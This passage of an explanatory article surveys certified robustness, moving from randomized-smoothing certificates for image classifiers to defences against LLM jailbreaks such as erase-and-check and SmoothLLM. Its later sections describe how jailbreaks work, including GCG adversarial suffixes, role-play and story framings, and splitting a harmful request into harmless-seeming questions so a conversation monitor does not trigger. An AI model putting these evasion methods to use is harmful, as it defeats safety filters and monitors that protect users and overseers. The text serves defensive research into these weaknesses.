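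All three attacks use binary search, which repeatedly halves the distance between an image with the original answer and one with a different answer. When the model votes over only a few copies, its answer near the boundary varies from one query to the next, and the search ends in the wrong place. The harmful perturbations still exist, though. When Maho and colleagues required a perturbation to work 80% of the time, it had to be only slightly larger than one that works half the time. The gap between attack and certificate can therefore widen just because randomness makes the attack less accurate.

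### Averaging or unpredictability?

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested whether the unpredictability of the noise protects a model. They used gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 to compare ordinary randomized smoothing with a version that adds the same noise patterns to every input. With about five or more noisy copies of each input, the two versions were equally robust, so the protection in this test came from averaging the network's answers over nearby inputs.

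Fresh noise can help an attacker who submits the same input many times and needs only one mistake. A model that has a 99% chance of answering correctly each time has only a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. A model with fixed noise gives the same answer every time. In Lucas and colleagues' experiments, repeated queries made the model with fresh noise less robust than the one with fixed noise, even with votes over 100 copies.

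However, fixed noise weakens the certificate. The certificate describes an ideal model, and a vote over noisy copies of the input reliably agrees with that model only if the noise is independent of the input. An attacker who knows the fixed noise patterns can search for an input on which the vote disagrees with the ideal model.

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) found that training a network on noisy images made it more robust even without voting, and that voting was not effective without such training.

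### One gap with several explanations

Recent comparisons have the same ambiguity. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) smooths a classifier that detects attacks in network traffic. The smoothed classifier's measured robustness was higher than its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The paper attributes the large margin to using only 200 noisy copies per input.

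That is one likely cause. At the usual error rate of 0.001, 200 unanimous votes certify only 1.83σ, less than half of what 100,000 would. But the experiment has at least three other possible causes:

- The attacks were designed for a different model, a set of decision trees, and then transferred to the smoothed one. An attack on the smoothed model itself could do more damage.
- The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget, while the certificates were for ℓ2.
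- The study measured robustness only on inputs that the model classified correctly without an attack, whereas certified accuracy counts all inputs. If a model is right on 80% of inputs and withstands attacks on 90% of those, the first measure gives 90%, but only 72% of all inputs are both correct and robust.

To find out whether a weak attack or a loose certificate causes a gap, a researcher has to tighten one of the limits. A more successful attack lowers the upper limit, and a certificate that uses more facts about the same model raises the lower one. For small inputs, exhaustive search can determine the cause. It did so for Lee and colleagues' black-and-white digits, where the gap of 15 percentage points for two-pixel changes is due entirely to the loose certificate.

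Another check is to run the attack on a two-class linear model, where the certificate is exact. If the attack fails just beyond the certified radius there, it is too weak to reveal anything about a neural network. Passing this check doesn't show that the attack is strong enough for a neural network, since a linear model is much easier to attack.

### Accuracy lost to noise

Even an exact certificate applies only to the smoothed model, which usually becomes less accurate with stronger noise, as in the ImageNet results of Sun and colleagues.

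Gao and colleagues give one reason. They prove that beyond some noise level, a network trained on noisy images may be unable to fit all of its training examples, even if it could fit them without noise. For example, suppose the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with the labels A, B and A. The best network for noisy copies of these inputs predicts the most probable label for each copy. Near 0, copies of the B example overlap with copies of the two A examples. With σ = 0.5, the network predicts B between about −0.5 and 0.5. About 68% of the noisy copies of 0 fall in that range, so the smoothed model predicts B at 0. Once σ exceeds about 0.66, the range is so narrow that fewer than half do, and the smoothed model predicts A at 0. Above 0.85, the network predicts A for every input.

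The smoothed model's radius at 0 is then infinite, but its answer there is wrong.

### Stable answers can be wrong

A wrong answer can have a large certified radius, because the radius measures only how stable the answer is. Certified accuracy leaves out wrong answers, but researchers can compute it only for inputs whose right labels they know. A user with a new input sees only the answer and its radius.

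*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) shows how smoothing itself can cause such errors. When a model's output is a number or a movement instead of a class, smoothing usually averages the outputs for the noisy copies. One of the paper's tests uses a simulated drone that can pass an obstacle on either side. If some copies lead to "go left" and others to "go right", the average is to fly straight at the obstacle, and small perturbations don't change that average much.

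In one simulation of 100 drone flights, the original controller crashed 36 times. A smoothed version that discards extreme outputs before averaging crashed 41 times. Figueiredo and colleagues instead group similar outputs, average within each group and choose one group at random, with larger groups more likely. This version crashed 10 times. Its certificate covers the controller's output at each step, not whether the drone arrives.

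### Changes that the budget does not measure

A norm budget also doesn't cover many changes that a person would hardly notice. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, says the smoothing guarantee covers additive perturbations, where the attacker adds a small amount to each value. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can be a much larger change. If the picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, the move changes every value by the full range. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is an ℓ2 distance of 388, while most of the certified radii so far have been below 4.

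Rewording a sentence can change every word but keep the meaning, which makes it hard to define a useful budget for language models. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certificates most naturally fit single components, such as the part that processes images. Certifying how a model follows instructions and generates its answer remains difficult. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) adds that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for text, because a language model reads discrete tokens.

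Most work on guarantees for language models therefore concerns the narrower problem of jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. One well-known attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that jailbreaks the model when the attacker appends it to the request.

### Checking a prompt with parts erased

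*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, a method that protects a safety filter against such additions. The method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the method rejects the prompt.

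The guarantee holds because, if an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The method therefore rejects the prompt whenever the filter would have flagged the request alone. This makes the certified accuracy on harmful prompts equal to the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, which can be measured without running an attack. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task. Without erasing, a GCG attack with 12 added tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero.

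This bound is tight in the worst case. Suppose a filter flags only exact copies of 92 out of 100 harmful requests, and none of the 92 is the beginning of one of the other eight. An attacker who appends tokens cannot hide the 92 from the method, but the method misses the other eight with or without an attack. The method's accuracy is therefore exactly 92%, so the filter's accuracy alone cannot guarantee more.

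The guarantee makes no assumption about how the filter or the language model reacts to strange text. It assumes only that the attacker leaves the request intact and adds no more than d tokens. Weaker restrictions on where the tokens go are possible, but they require many more checks. For a 50-token prompt, the number of versions is:

| Attack | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
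| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 811 |
| Up to six separate tokens anywhere | About 18 million |

On Kumar and colleagues' test prompts, checking for six separate tokens with DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt. They also offer faster variants that check only some versions of the prompt. One of these caught more than 90% of GCG attacks with 30% of the checks, but it has no guarantee.

More checks also give the filter more chances to raise a false alarm. When guarding against additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, the method with Llama 2 accepted 97% of safe prompts. This rate was measured rather than proved, because the theorem covers only harmful prompts.

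### SmoothLLM and fragile suffixes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to jailbreaks. The method makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and runs the language model on all of them. A judge, usually another program, decides which responses are jailbroken, and the method returns a response that agrees with the majority. This relies on the fragility of the adversarial suffixes that the GCG attack produces. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%, from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2.

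The certificate turns this observation into the assumption that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. The probability that one copy is safe is then the probability that the random changes alter at least k characters of the suffix. The binomial distribution gives the probability that at least half of the copies are safe.

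The SmoothLLM formula gives the exact probability for every k-unstable suffix. But it covers only suffixes that are assumed to be fragile, and an attacker can look for one that isn't, whereas a certificate for an image classifier covers every perturbation within the budget. Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying". They also tried a GCG attack designed against their defence. It was no stronger than the ordinary GCG attack, but this doesn't prove that a stronger one is impossible.

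Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, using 500 harmful requests. The success rate of the attacks fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. They therefore propose a weaker assumption, in which a suffix with at least k changed characters still works with probability at most ε. (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still states the certificate with the original assumption.)

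In the paper's example, a prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 of the 240 in each copy. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, at least six of the changes fall in the suffix in 98% of copies, so each copy has at least a 93% chance of being safe. With ten copies, at least half are safe more than 99.99% of the time.

For this last step, the formula needs a limit on each suffix's success rate, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra obtain the 5% from a curve fitted to the success rate over many prompts. That average could mean that every suffix works on 5% of its changed copies, in which case the vote stops almost all attacks. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes survive any change and the rest survive none, in which case the vote cannot stop that 5%. Their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%, which could mean that some suffixes do survive any change, or that the judge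 makes errors. Testing each suffix repeatedly would show whether the successes are spread across all suffixes or concentrated in a few.

SmoothLLM also lowers accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

### Jailbreaks with nothing to erase

Both defences are designed for attacks that sit in a separate piece of text. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested the defences on jailbreaks written as ordinary, fluent requests, such as a scene in a story or a role for the model to play. They collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

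The jailbreaks succeeded at exactly the same rate however many tokens erase-and-check erased. This does not contradict the theorem, because these prompts do not contain a plainly worded harmful request that erasing could uncover. SmoothLLM made some of the jailbreaks succeed more often than they did with no defence. One possible cause, which Robey and colleagues had noticed, is that when a prompt contains too many random changes, the language model may reply that the question makes no sense, and some judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

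The attackers in this study did not know which defence they faced and did not adapt to it. The prompts were already public, so these failures required no new attack.

A guarantee can also fail on inputs unlike those it was derived for. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up evidence of harmful intent over a conversation and stops the chat when the total is high enough. Its stopping rule is provably close to the fastest possible if the evidence tends to rise once an attack begins. But an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each seem harmless, such as what a chemical is used for. The evidence then may not rise, and the monitor did not trigger in 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.
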